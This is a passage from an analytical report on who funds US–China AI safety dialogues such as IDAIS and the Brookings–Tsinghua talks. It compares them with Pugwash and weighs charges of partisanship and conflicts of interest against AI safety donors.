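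SAIF discloses less about its donors' influence. Its public descriptions of IDAIS do not explain who chooses the guests or whether donors may suggest names and subjects. The four founders might make the final decisions, as the Continuing Committee did at Pugwash, or SAIF's staff might decide and then consult them. The grant agreements would help clarify this, but they are private, and Packard and Coefficient Giving each describe the purpose of a grant in a single sentence. It is somewhat reassuring that no signatory is listed as an employee of Coefficient Giving, Packard or Tallinn's fund.

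The organisers, however, do sign the statements. Six of the thirty-two signatories in Venice, nearly one in five, came from organisations that provided staff or a venue or handled the money. Four worked for SAIF, and the other two were Gleave, the head of the fiscal sponsor, and Dawn Nakagawa, the president of the Berggruen Institute. Eaton's guests thanked him in their 1957 statement, but he did not sign it.

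Some of the organisers had good reason to take part, since Gleave is an AI researcher and SAIF employs people who study AI policy. The scientists were also eminent enough to ignore the organisers. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize winner who signed in Venice, is unlikely to have accepted a sentence just because a policy researcher wanted it. Still, the organisers could more easily defend the dialogue's independence if only the scientists signed.

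### Pugwash as a precedent

IDAIS has invoked the Cold War from early on. In their Beijing statement, the participants wrote that "international scientific and governmental coordination helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe" and that humanity now had to coordinate again. *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, published after the Venice meeting in Noema, the Berggruen Institute's magazine, likens the dialogue to Pugwash.

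Open Philanthropy, the largest known donor to SAIF, had taken an interest in Pugwash well before IDAIS existed. It was paying the Urban Institute, a research organisation in Washington, for work on the history of philanthropy, which included Paul Rubinson's review of the literature on Pugwash. In his 2019 post on the review, Karnofsky concluded that there was a strong case that the conferences had moved governments towards cooperation and disarmament, particularly through the test-ban treaty of 1963 and the missile-defence treaty of 1972. He also concluded that they had always struggled for money, although they needed little and got most of it from philanthropists. Together, these conclusions suggested that donors had reduced the risk of a global catastrophe for very little money.

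He cautioned that he had read a literature review, not a detailed case study, and was taking its claims at face value. He also doubted that a grantmaker in 2019 would find another Pugwash in need of money, since total giving had grown so much.

The case that Pugwash had influence depends heavily on testimony from people who took part. Negotiators of both treaties credited the conferences, and Gorbachev credited advisers who had attended them. Such people know things that no archive records, such as where they first heard an argument. But they tend to remember the conversations that produced results, and an official who found Pugwash a waste of time had little reason to say so in his memoirs. The treaties also had other causes, including the US government's own wish to negotiate about missile defence.

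Similar evidence has begun to appear for IDAIS. In the press release on the Venice meeting, Ya-Qin Zhang said that many governments, "including China", had used IDAIS statements as a source for policies and regulations. Zhang is well placed to know, but he is one of the founders, the press release came from the dialogue's fiscal sponsor, and he named no policy. A regulation that borrowed a recognisable idea from one of the statements would be stronger evidence.

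A second weakness is that the review covers only Pugwash, which is famous because people think it worked. If donors support ten dialogues at $500,000 a year each and one helps to bring about a treaty, they have spent $5 million a year to get that success, because they could not tell in advance which dialogue would succeed. During the Cold War, the joint foundation that Velikhov chaired faded away, and the scheme to check the dismantling of warheads in Ukraine failed. Nobody has counted all the failed dialogues, so we don't know how much donors spend for each success.

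Open Philanthropy's funding of the review is a smaller problem. It could not have funded the review to prepare for IDAIS, which was still four years away, and Karnofsky's doubts about present-day opportunities made further grants of this kind look less attractive. Rubinson was also an unlikely choice for a funder who wanted praise, since he has argued that scientists on both sides helped make a comprehensive test ban unattainable.

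Karnofsky's doubt rested on the idea that Pugwash had been short of money because philanthropy was small. But some donors had stayed away because they feared being associated with Pugwash. Growth in total giving does not remove that reluctance, and a donor may now feel it about a dialogue with China.

Later events partly support him. Eminent scientists set up a new series of conferences and raised more than $500,000. But at least a large share of the money came from the grantmaker he was writing for, which had evidently decided that there was an opening after all. Whether another donor would have paid if Coefficient Giving had declined depends on how many others SAIF approached and how many of them refused, and neither number is public. There is also no sign that the 2019 post led to the grants.

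### The price then and now

In 2019 Karnofsky put the value of US Pugwash's 1963 budget request at "something like $500,000", rounding up from about $410,000. American consumer prices rose by a little over a quarter between early 2019 and 2025, so the request was worth about $520,000 in 2025 dollars.

Packard's first grant would have covered nearly three-fifths of that. It was larger than US Pugwash's entire 1964 income, which was less than $220,000 in the same dollars. Coefficient Giving's two grants total about 2.2 times the budget US Pugwash requested in 1963. Whether that is generous depends on how long the grants run, which is not stated. Spread over two years, they would provide slightly more than the 1963 request each year; over three years, they would provide only about three-quarters of it annually.

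The confirmed grants, spread over 2024, 2025 and 2026, total about $540,000 a year, almost exactly what the Americans had hoped for in 1963. Including Tallinn's $500,000 would raise the figure to about $705,000 a year. Three years is a guess at the period the money covers, so the close match is partly luck, but the sums are clearly of the same order of magnitude.

US Pugwash, though, was only one national group, whereas SAIF organises a whole dialogue and does other work. IDAIS therefore looks cheap, since SAIF seems to run the entire series for about what US Pugwash wanted for its own part in Pugwash. But the IDAIS figure leaves out the partners' contributions and anything the Chinese institutions pay, and the meetings are much smaller. The first four statements had between about twenty and thirty-two signatories, far fewer than the number of people who attended later annual Pugwash conferences.

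The clearest difference between SAIF and Pugwash is in staff. SAIF had four people at the Venice meeting, when it was about a year old and still part of FAR.AI, whereas Pugwash, after 46 years and a Nobel Peace Prize, had three full-time employees worldwide. If Coefficient Giving's grants were for operating expenses, as their title suggests, they pay for the office between meetings, which Pugwash found the hardest part of a dialogue to fund. In March 2026, before the London meeting, Heide was able to take a delegation to Tsinghua to discuss AI safety with Yao and his colleagues.

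## Other US–China AI dialogues and what they disclose about funding

In October 2019, four years before IDAIS first met, Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, began private talks on AI and national security. They had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Most participants study security policy and some have worked in government, so the talks are closer to ordinary Track II than to a scientist dialogue.

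### Brookings, Tsinghua and an iron-ore fortune

Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, a commentary from early 2024, names the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation as funders of the dialogue. Berggruen later lent IDAIS its house in Venice. Minderoo is the foundation of Andrew Forrest, an Australian who made his fortune selling iron ore, mostly to China. Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense who led the American team, said at a public webinar in January 2025 that the dialogue "would not be possible" without Minderoo's support (Brookings, *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations*, 2025).

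Minderoo seems to have paid from the start, since Xiao Qian, CISS's deputy director, thanked it for supporting the first round (the webinar's automated transcript garbles the name). Kahl did not mention Berggruen, which may have stopped paying by then. Brookings disclosed no amounts on either occasion, and it is not clear who has paid for the rounds since February 2025.

Forrest is in a similar line of business to Cyrus Eaton, and he opened the webinar with a speech, as Eaton had opened the 1957 conference. He said the dialogue started between him and "a very senior leader in town". Xiao, however, remembered Brookings approaching a former Chinese vice foreign minister after a conference session in Beijing in July 2019. Both accounts could be true if Forrest had already offered money. The headline of *‘No Harm to Citizens’* generously credits him with facilitating "historic" talks, much as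 newspapers once called Eaton the founder of Pugwash.

Forrest also has a cause, summed up as "no harm to citizens". He hopes AI will let armies spare civilians and instead threaten the leaders who start wars. Unlike Eaton, who mostly campaigned about relations with Moscow, Forrest campaigns on the subject his experts discuss, so a critic could reasonably ask whether they would publish a conclusion he disliked. Kahl reminded the audience of Brookings' independence just before Forrest spoke. The published work partly supports Kahl. The two teams agreed that weapons using AI should follow the existing laws of war, which already protect civilians, but they did not adopt Forrest's slogan or theory. Nothing suggests that he has asked them to endorse a government's proposal, as Eaton did in 1959.

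The main product is a pair of glossaries in which the Americans and the Chinese each define terms such as "autonomous weapons" and "loss of control", so that each side can see what the other means. They chose not to negotiate shared definitions, which would probably have been vaguer. The American list, Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), relies heavily on Pentagon documents. At the twelfth round, in Munich in February 2025, the teams proposed 20 terms for AI risks and exchanged definitions of nine, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks(Part I)* (2025). The American team added one more in January 2026.

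This work is slow, but the participants also claim a larger result. By early 2024 they had agreed that humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Biden and Xi endorsed the same principle in Lima that November. Kahl said the participants were proud of this, though he did not quite claim that the dialogue had caused it. The Pentagon had already committed to human control of nuclear launches in its 2022 policy review, so the idea was familiar in Washington. The private talks may have helped more in China, by giving experts in Beijing time to consider a promise their government had not yet made.

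### Two meetings in Geneva

The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation focused mainly on the Middle East, brought American AI companies and Chinese experts together in Geneva in July and October 2023. The *Financial Times* made the meetings public in January 2024. According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Tech and geopolitics*, which relays that report, scientists and policy experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere met people from Tsinghua and Chinese state institutions. Participants said they discussed the technology's risks and encouraging investment in safety research.

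No Chinese company seems to have attended. The Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Technology Hegemony War US-China AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'* lists ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu as absent, and DailyAI adds that Google DeepMind was briefed but did not take part. So the developers of the leading American models were talking to academics and officials rather than to their Chinese counterparts. IDAIS did involve a Chinese company a few months later, when ByteDance's head of research signed its Beijing statement.

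Salman Shaikh, the group's founder, told the *Financial Times* that he wanted to bring "key US and Chinese actors" together and to underscore the risks and opportunities of widely used AI models, according to The Virginia Star's *U.S. Firms Worked Covertly with Chinese Experts to Brainstorm AI Policy* (2024). There is no public account of who paid him. A foundation, a government or the companies themselves could have done so. Company funding would be the most awkward, because the talks were about the risks of the companies' own technology.

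### Looking for a third funder

There are many other US–China AI talks. NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) describes an informal network of them at think tanks and universities, and DefenseScoop (2024) covered a meeting of American and Chinese AI experts in Thailand. Apart from IDAIS and the Brookings talks, it is hard to find any whose organisers have said who funds them.

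In a typical meeting, the Asia Society, an American non-profit, and the International Department of the Chinese Communist Party brought together about 40 officials, scholars and business people in Beijing on 25 August 2026. *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing* (Feng, 2026) names both hosts and several speakers but no funder. AI was at most one of the subjects discussed. John L. Thornton, co-chair of the Asia Society's trustees, was among the Americans present, and the Brookings centre that helps to run the AI talks is named after him. Such meetings may have fewer supporters than the number of meetings suggests.

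| Dialogue | Organisers | Participants | Funder | Sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI and national security, since 2019 | Brookings and Tsinghua CISS | Security and technology experts, some former officials | Minderoo Foundation and Berggruen Institute, both named by Brookings | Not public | Parallel glossaries and research reports |
| Geneva meetings, 2023 | Shaikh Group | OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere; Tsinghua and Chinese state institutions | Not public | Not public | None known |
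| Track 1.5 Dialogue, 2026 | Asia Society and the Party's International Department | About 40 officials, scholars and business people | Not public | Not public | Official summary |

### What confidentiality protects

An AI researcher who admits a weakness in his company's model could embarrass his employer, and a Chinese professor who criticises her government's policy risks much more. Neither will speak freely if they might be quoted in a newspaper. Governments also like confidential talks because they can use the ideas that work and disown the rest. David Edelman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a former official who takes part in the Brookings dialogue, says in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that governments have "total deniability" about the results. Brookings says the two teams worked discreetly in part to help the governments gain confidence in dealing with each other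 directly.

These are good reasons to keep the conversation private, but they apply much less to the funding, because a donor's name does not reveal what anyone said. Withholding the name also invites readers to guess. After the Geneva meetings became public, some headlines called them "secret" or "covert", and an organiser who could have named an unremarkable foundation as the funder would have found it easier to respond.

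There are also reasons not to name a donor. A Chinese university may hesitate to let its staff attend a meeting if the donor has criticised Beijing, and a donor who expects abuse at home may prefer not to give at all. But the Brookings dialogue suggests that these risks are manageable. Xiao thanked Minderoo in public, with two Chinese colleagues on the panel, and the talks continued. Even Brookings doesn't name its funders consistently. The "Acknowledgements and disclosures" section of its glossary credits the experts and the staff but not the funders, and the introduction to the Tsinghua team's 2026 report doesn't mention them either.

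### Paying for a meeting in China

A foreign foundation, association or think tank that funds a conference in Beijing, or does other work on the mainland, must follow China's law on overseas non-governmental organisations, in force since January 2017. It can register an office with the police if an approved Chinese institution supervises it. Otherwise it can run a temporary activity for up to a year through a Chinese partner, such as a public university. The partner obtains any permits, notifies the police at least 15 days ahead and handles the money through its own bank account.

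A foundation that does neither may not operate in China or pay a Chinese person or institution to act for it, and the recipient of such a payment would also be breaking the law. The law also bars foreign organisations from taking part in or funding political activities. It does not define "political", so the ban might cover a meeting about military AI. Exchanges between foreign and Chinese universities, or between scientific institutes, come under separate rules, so a university can arrange a visit more easily than a grantmaker can.

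One way to deal with this is to find a strong local partner. IDAIS had two for its 2025 meeting in Shanghai, and the Asia Society's partner was a department of the Communist Party. But a Chinese institution then handles the permits, and perhaps the money, and can stop the meeting by withdrawing. The scientists' statement is still their own, but the state has a say over whether they meet.

Another way is to meet outside the mainland. The Brookings teams first met in Beijing but have since met regularly in what Brookings calls neutral countries, although Germany, where they have met at least twice, is an American ally. The law applies to activities on the mainland, so it should pose little risk to a foundation that pays Brookings for a hotel in Munich. The organisers may also have gone abroad for other reasons: many of the people they want to see are in Munich every February for a large security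 conference, and neither delegation has to worry about its host listening in. The Chinese delegates still need their state employers' permission to travel.

### When the governments talk too

Private donors paid for some of these meetings because the two governments were hardly discussing AI. The governments now discuss it more, though not smoothly. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson* (2024) called the talks "candid and constructive", but Ryan Hass, who directs Brookings' China centre, calls them "shambolic" because the two sides had not agreed on an agenda before arriving. A Carnegie Endowment (2026) commentary also found no meaningful progress. The officials did not meet again for at least two years.

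Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart the talks, and on 25 September, after Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI of any kind, and the Chinese text calls the talks the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions, which otherwise largely agree. The governments would discuss risks and benefits, hold another exchange by or in November, and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that the plan neither limits what either country may build nor provides for verification, and compares it to the voluntary measures that the Cold War powers used to avoid misreading each other.

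Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that a week later it was still not publicly known who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert.

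Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for AI to always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions made with AI. That would go well beyond the 2024 promise on nuclear weapons, but no written statement included it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. It is unclear whether officials held the promised November exchange or the presidents' conversation replaced it.

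Parts of the official plan resemble proposals from the unofficial talks. In an essay written before Trump's May visit, Xiao recommended better communication about major AI incidents and joint discussion of safety testing. Her colleague Sun Chenghao suggested extending the promise of human control from nuclear weapons to other strategic systems, and starting on the details in Track II. Within months the governments had taken up versions of all three ideas. But a hotline for accidents is an obvious proposal, and according to War on the Rocks, American officials proposed this one to a Chinese vice premier in New York. Xiao and Sun had published their advice and may well have an audience in Beijing. The American team's influence is harder to see, since someone who served under Biden seems an unlikely adviser to Trump's treasury secretary.

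Edelman makes a more modest case for the private talks. He argues that outsiders can spend a hundred hours discussing a question or write a 50-page study of it, which officials lack the time to do. He concedes that Track II can never have better access than the governments' own channel, and hopes only that it contributes better ideas.

A stronger argument is that the Brookings and Tsinghua teams held five rounds of talks between February 2024 and June 2026, while the officials met once and then stopped. A donor who withdrew in May 2024 because the governments seemed to have taken over would have left just before the private talks became the more active of the two. The presidents back the new official channel, but they also backed the old one, and the US government announced new limits on remote access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

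Private meetings can also include people a government channel may leave out. Most serious incidents would probably begin inside a company, whose engineers would be the first to know whether a model had malfunctioned or someone had used it for an attack. The two governments have not said what counts as an incident worth reporting. Researchers from American and Chinese developers could work through examples together. Participants in the Geneva meetings might have done this if any Chinese company had attended. The researchers would need a sponsor other than the companies, and ideally they would disclose who it was.

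## Charges of partisanship and self-interest against AI safety donors

In October 2023, the month IDAIS first met, Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. The main billionaires were Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, the couple behind Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). The article examined their spending on American AI policy, not on dialogues. Critics have since accused AI safety donors of funding a whole field of apparently separate groups, of serving the Democratic Party and of protecting their shares in AI companies. Other critics object to meetings with Chinese AI scientists, whoever pays for them. People often make these charges together, but the evidence for some is much better than for others.

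### A few donors behind many groups

Politico's main example was the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that pays the salaries of technology experts while they work in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for Horizon's first fellows in 2022. In the spring of 2023 it gave the RAND Corporation $15.5 million for research on AI and biosecurity. It had also given $97 million to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University that had hardly any other funders. *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) put Open Philanthropy's total spending on the dangers of future AI at more than $330 million. Its two grants to SAIF come to about a third of one per cent of that.

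The best-known critics at this stage were not conservatives. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that talk of extinction would distract Congress from biased software, misinformation and the loss of privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had helped write an AI Bill of Rights for the Biden White House, dismissed the donors' worries as "speculative science fiction". Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, made the narrower complaint that congressional fellows should not work on issues where their funder wants a particular policy.

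David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI adviser, took up the charge in the autumn of 2025, blaming a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for turning Americans against AI. Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, according to *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025). She had mapped hundreds of groups and traced more than $1 billion to a handful of donors, including Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency trader later convicted of fraud. All the donors had links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time.

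Sacks also cited a poll in which 83 per cent of people in China, but only 39 per cent in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. He attributed the gap to "propaganda money", but the two countries differ in many other ways. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs. A campaign about human extinction would not easily explain those fears.

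Some later investigations have named more people without adding much evidence. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* reports that Georgetown kept paying a CSET researcher after he went to work for the government. But the government reimbursed Georgetown monthly, so CSET's donor was not covering his salary. In October 2026 The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* accused the effective altruism movement of orchestrating that summer's calls for a slowdown. Its evidence against one organiser includes an account he opened on an online forum in 2015 and a conference talk in 2016. Such details show that people in the field know one another, but not that a donor instructed them.

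The grantees reply that they make their own decisions. RAND told Politico that it has strict rules against funders influencing its findings, and CSET said it chose its own projects and recommendations. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, said it funded many people who did not particularly share its concerns about catastrophe. He also said it had played no active part in choosing Horizon's fellows. When Open Philanthropy described the fellowship in August 2022, it invited candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, although it also promised to value "ideological diversity".

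The critics are right that the money is concentrated. FAR.AI, which ran IDAIS until SAIF became independent, calls its funders diverse in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). It names five principal supporters: Coefficient Giving, CSET, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the AI Safety Fund and Schmidt Sciences. But Coefficient Giving was CSET's largest donor as of 2023, and the AI Safety Fund's donors include Schmidt Sciences and Tallinn, for whom the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommends grants.

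Even advice on how to run a dialogue comes from this circle. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) produced *International AI safety dialogues*, a guide for organisers. The institute started with money from another think tank, Rethink Priorities, which had received $2.7 million from Open Philanthropy for work on AI governance. The advice may still be good. But if Coefficient Giving lost interest in dialogues, many of the organisations most likely to help SAIF would be ones that depended on the same donor.

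### Gifts to Democrats and money on the other side

The Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group, made the charge of party bias in 2026 in *The $43 Billion Machine*, which puts Moskovitz's political donations at $135 million, all to Democrats. American law makes most such gifts public, so a badly wrong figure would be easy to expose.

The group's larger totals are less convincing. It counts $611 million in political giving by a wider network, 99.8 per cent of it to Democrats, but more than three-quarters of the money came from people other than Moskovitz. One of them is Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, whom Observer's *How A.I.’s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences* (2026) describes as an AI investor and a major Democratic donor. His reasons for backing Democrats may have nothing to do with AI safety. The Bull Moose Project also counts $3.9 billion in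 grants by Coefficient Giving as part of the "machine", but according to Forbes India's *Change agents*, the largest share of Moskovitz and Tuna's giving has gone to global health, including work on malaria and clean water.

The "left-wing" label predated the figures. The Daily Caller News Foundation applied it to Open Philanthropy in 2023, at the start of its retelling of Politico's story. By November 2026, a White House memo had accused effective altruists of preferring "shrimp over families", according to Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, conceded that the movement's ideas were strange enough for people to misunderstand them.

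Coefficient Giving describes its AI policy work as nonpartisan, and the placement of Horizon's fellows partly supports this. In 2023 the fellows worked for Democrats and for two Republican senators, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. AI company money also goes to both parties. The Stanford Review notes that Anthropic ranks among the largest contributors to Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, who both introduced AI safety bills in July 2026.

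Anthropic also gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards and funds a separate political committee for each party. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* points out that at least $5.5 million of the money the group passed on came from donors other than Anthropic. The group keeps those donors' names secret, although it campaigns for transparency.

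Opponents of regulation also have a great deal of money. Leading the Future, a super PAC, launched in August 2025 with plans to spend $100 million supporting politicians friendly to AI (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). (A super PAC may spend unlimited sums on campaigns but may not give to candidates.) Business Standard's *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders gave another $50 million. According to Truthout's *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party’s AI Plan*, the super PAC spent more than $8 million trying to defeat Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law.

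These groups do not divide strictly along party lines either. Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'* quotes a *New York Times* analysis which found that the four main AI super PACs had spent $28 million supporting Democrats and nearly $19 million supporting Republicans. The four include groups for and against regulation. According to the advocacy group Public Citizen, AI executives had also given more than $220 million to Trump's super PAC and other projects linked to him.

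The money spent by their wealthy opponents makes it hard to portray AI safety donors as a political force that nobody in Washington can match, but it will not make someone who distrusts Moskovitz for giving to Democrats trust him more. Brockman's experience also suggests that the politics of a donor on either side can embarrass the people around him. Brockman told OpenAI's staff in September 2026 that the super PAC had become a distraction for them and that he had no plans to give it more money.

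### Shares in Anthropic

Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI a $30 million grant in 2017, but Forbes India reports that neither Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, nor their foundation owns a stake in OpenAI.

In 2023 critics quoted by Politico connected these ties to a proposal that companies should need a licence to develop advanced AI. Raji said only a few companies could cope with such a system, so it would entrench the leaders, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Levine replied that the rules would cover only the most powerful models and so would burden the richest companies most. Both may be right, because a start-up that builds small models would be exempt at first but would need a licence just as it became a serious competitor.

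On 14 October 2025 Sacks repeated the charge from the White House, accusing Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* quotes the company's co-founder Jack Clark, who found the attack "perplexing". In 2023 Clark had publicly opposed licences because they looked like "picking winners".

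By March 2026 Sacks was less sure of Anthropic's motive. He said it might be ideology rather than a wish to shut out competitors, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative advocacy site. If so, the charge of self-interest would largely fail, though the company might still be wrong about regulation.

The value of Moskovitz's Anthropic shares has risen sharply. Tuna told Forbes that the couple had moved them into a non-profit vehicle in early 2025, partly to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". Forbes estimated that November that they were worth $500 million, and later put the holding at no more than 0.8 per cent of the company. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* calculates that 0.8 per cent could be worth more than $7 billion at Anthropic's May 2026 valuation. The holding may be worth much less, because 0.8 per cent is a ceiling.

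Protos was covering a post by Kevin Bass, a Substack writer, which drew nearly five million views in September 2026. Bass alleged that Moskovitz's shares helped to fund METR, a non-profit that tests Anthropic's models for dangerous abilities, and that this made METR's reviews suspect. Protos did not check the allegation. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, although they give it free use of their models. Moskovitz replied that the shares were entirely in the couple's foundation and brought them "no personal benefit". Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, added that the shares had not gone to his organisation.

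Because of the transfer, Moskovitz should not get richer if Anthropic's shares rise, but his philanthropy will have more money for the causes he and Tuna support, and presumably for grants that Coefficient Giving recommends. Coefficient Giving's staff could unintentionally come to favour rules that suit Anthropic.

Personal ties add to the suspicion. Holden Karnofsky, who wrote Open Philanthropy's 2019 post on Pugwash, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and now works for the company. Levine told Politico that the Open Philanthropy officer on Anthropic's board had no financial interest in the company. That disclosure is useful, but neither Levine nor Tuna, in answering the charge, described a recusal rule that would keep people with ties to a company away from grants that affect it. Selling the shares would be a more complete answer.

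Tallinn led Anthropic's 2021 funding round, and the size of his current stake doesn't seem to be public. But his giving doesn't look like an attempt to raise the company's share price. The Survival and Flourishing Fund supports Encode AI, which helped to organise a July 2026 open letter in which 1,300 employees of American AI companies asked the government to slow the automation of AI development. A slowdown would probably cost Anthropic's shareholders money, at least at first, as would the IDAIS proposal to ban systems that improve themselves without human help.

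### The AI Safety Fund and new fortunes

The AI Safety Fund has combined company and foundation money since October 2023. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, together with Tallinn, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, contributed a total of more than $10 million. At first, an outside administrator, Meridian, kept the companies at some distance from the grants. But Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' industry body, has managed the fund directly since then.

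This makes the fund a riskier source for a dialogue than it was in 2023. The Forum does not publish each donor's share, so outsiders cannot tell whether the foundations are major contributors or mainly lend the fund respectability. The fund supported FAR.AI in 2025, the year SAIF completed its separation, but FAR.AI says its new funding is for research, fellowships and workshops. If SAIF itself applied, it would be asking for money from companies whose employees attend its meetings.

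SAIF refuses money from corporate AI labs, but that rule may become less useful as employees of those labs turn their shares into charitable gifts. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, a pledge that the Bull Moose Project expects to produce tens of billions of dollars. Anthropic and OpenAI are both preparing to sell shares to the public, which should eventually make it easier for employees to sell theirs.

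The gifts that Observer lists so far have little to do with dialogues. Anthropic and the Gates Foundation have committed $200 million to programmes that use Anthropic's model, Claude, in health care and farming. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave $14 million to a study of cash payments to poorer Americans.

### Chinese scientists on Capitol Hill

On 29 April 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders held a public discussion in the US Capitol on the threat AI poses to humanity. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* (2026), the panel included Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and David Krueger, an AI researcher in Montreal. Two Chinese experts joined online: Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor who chairs a national committee on AI governance, and Zeng Yi, who heads a safety institute in Beijing.

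Before Bernie Sanders convened US and Chinese scientists on AI, Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, attacked him for "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI", as Responsible Statecraft reported. In Fox News' *Bernie Sanders' plans to schmooze with top Beijing AI experts ignites backlash*, the Republican congressman Pat Harrigan objects to Tsinghua's ties to the Communist Party. Rick Crawford, who chairs the House Intelligence Committee, called Sanders a threat to national security, according to Particle News, a news aggregator. Sanders answered that if Trump could sit down with Xi, leading scientists from the two countries could too, according to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026).

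Three weeks later, the Washington think tank Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026) made a broader charge, calling the panel "the culmination of an influence campaign". It documents Xue's and Zeng's many appearances in Chinese state media, and traces money from European billionaires and an American businessman living in Shanghai to groups that campaign against data centres or American technology policy. It does not trace any of that money to the panel or to a meeting of scientists. Republican senator Tom Cotton asked the Justice Department to investigate the influence campaign against data centres, according to Fox News' *Sen Tom Cotton urges DOJ to probe Chinese bid*.

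A House subcommittee heard a more careful version in September, according to IANS's *China targets US AI buildout*. The institute's head of research warned against treating every American who opposes data centres as part of a foreign campaign. Matthew Johnson of the Jamestown Foundation, another think tank, said that Beijing cannot simply command an American institution, so it cultivates relationships inside it. This argument bears most directly on scientist dialogues, because they are meant to create lasting relationships and their Chinese participants usually work for the state.

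IAPS's *Topics for Track IIs* addresses a different worry, that participants will give away secrets. It recommends subjects that should reveal little about what a company's models can do, such as safety tests, outside audits and each country's experience with regulation. Keeping to these subjects would protect technical secrets but would not stop a Chinese official from cultivating an American professor.

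On 14 May, about two weeks after attacking the panel, Bessent said in Beijing that the two governments were discussing AI guardrails (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). This did not necessarily contradict his earlier criticism, since negotiating with China is different from asking Chinese experts to advise Congress. But the administration's own talks with Beijing made it harder to argue that any conversation with China about AI safety helped a rival.

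Support in Congress still leans towards one party. The 29 House members who asked the administration for an AI dialogue that September were all Democrats, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026). Worry about AI companies is more widely shared. The Straits Times' *Trump advisers meet Anthropic executive over AI safety* reports that Sanders and Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon both warned that these companies were putting human interests at risk. Trump called fears about AI "a hoax" that month.

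### Attacks on the dialogues themselves

No American official, member of Congress or newspaper seems to have attacked IDAIS or the Brookings–Tsinghua talks by name over their funding. The Sanders panel is the closest case, but it was a single public event organised by a politician. Harrigan's objection to Tsinghua would apply equally to Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, two of the four founders of IDAIS.

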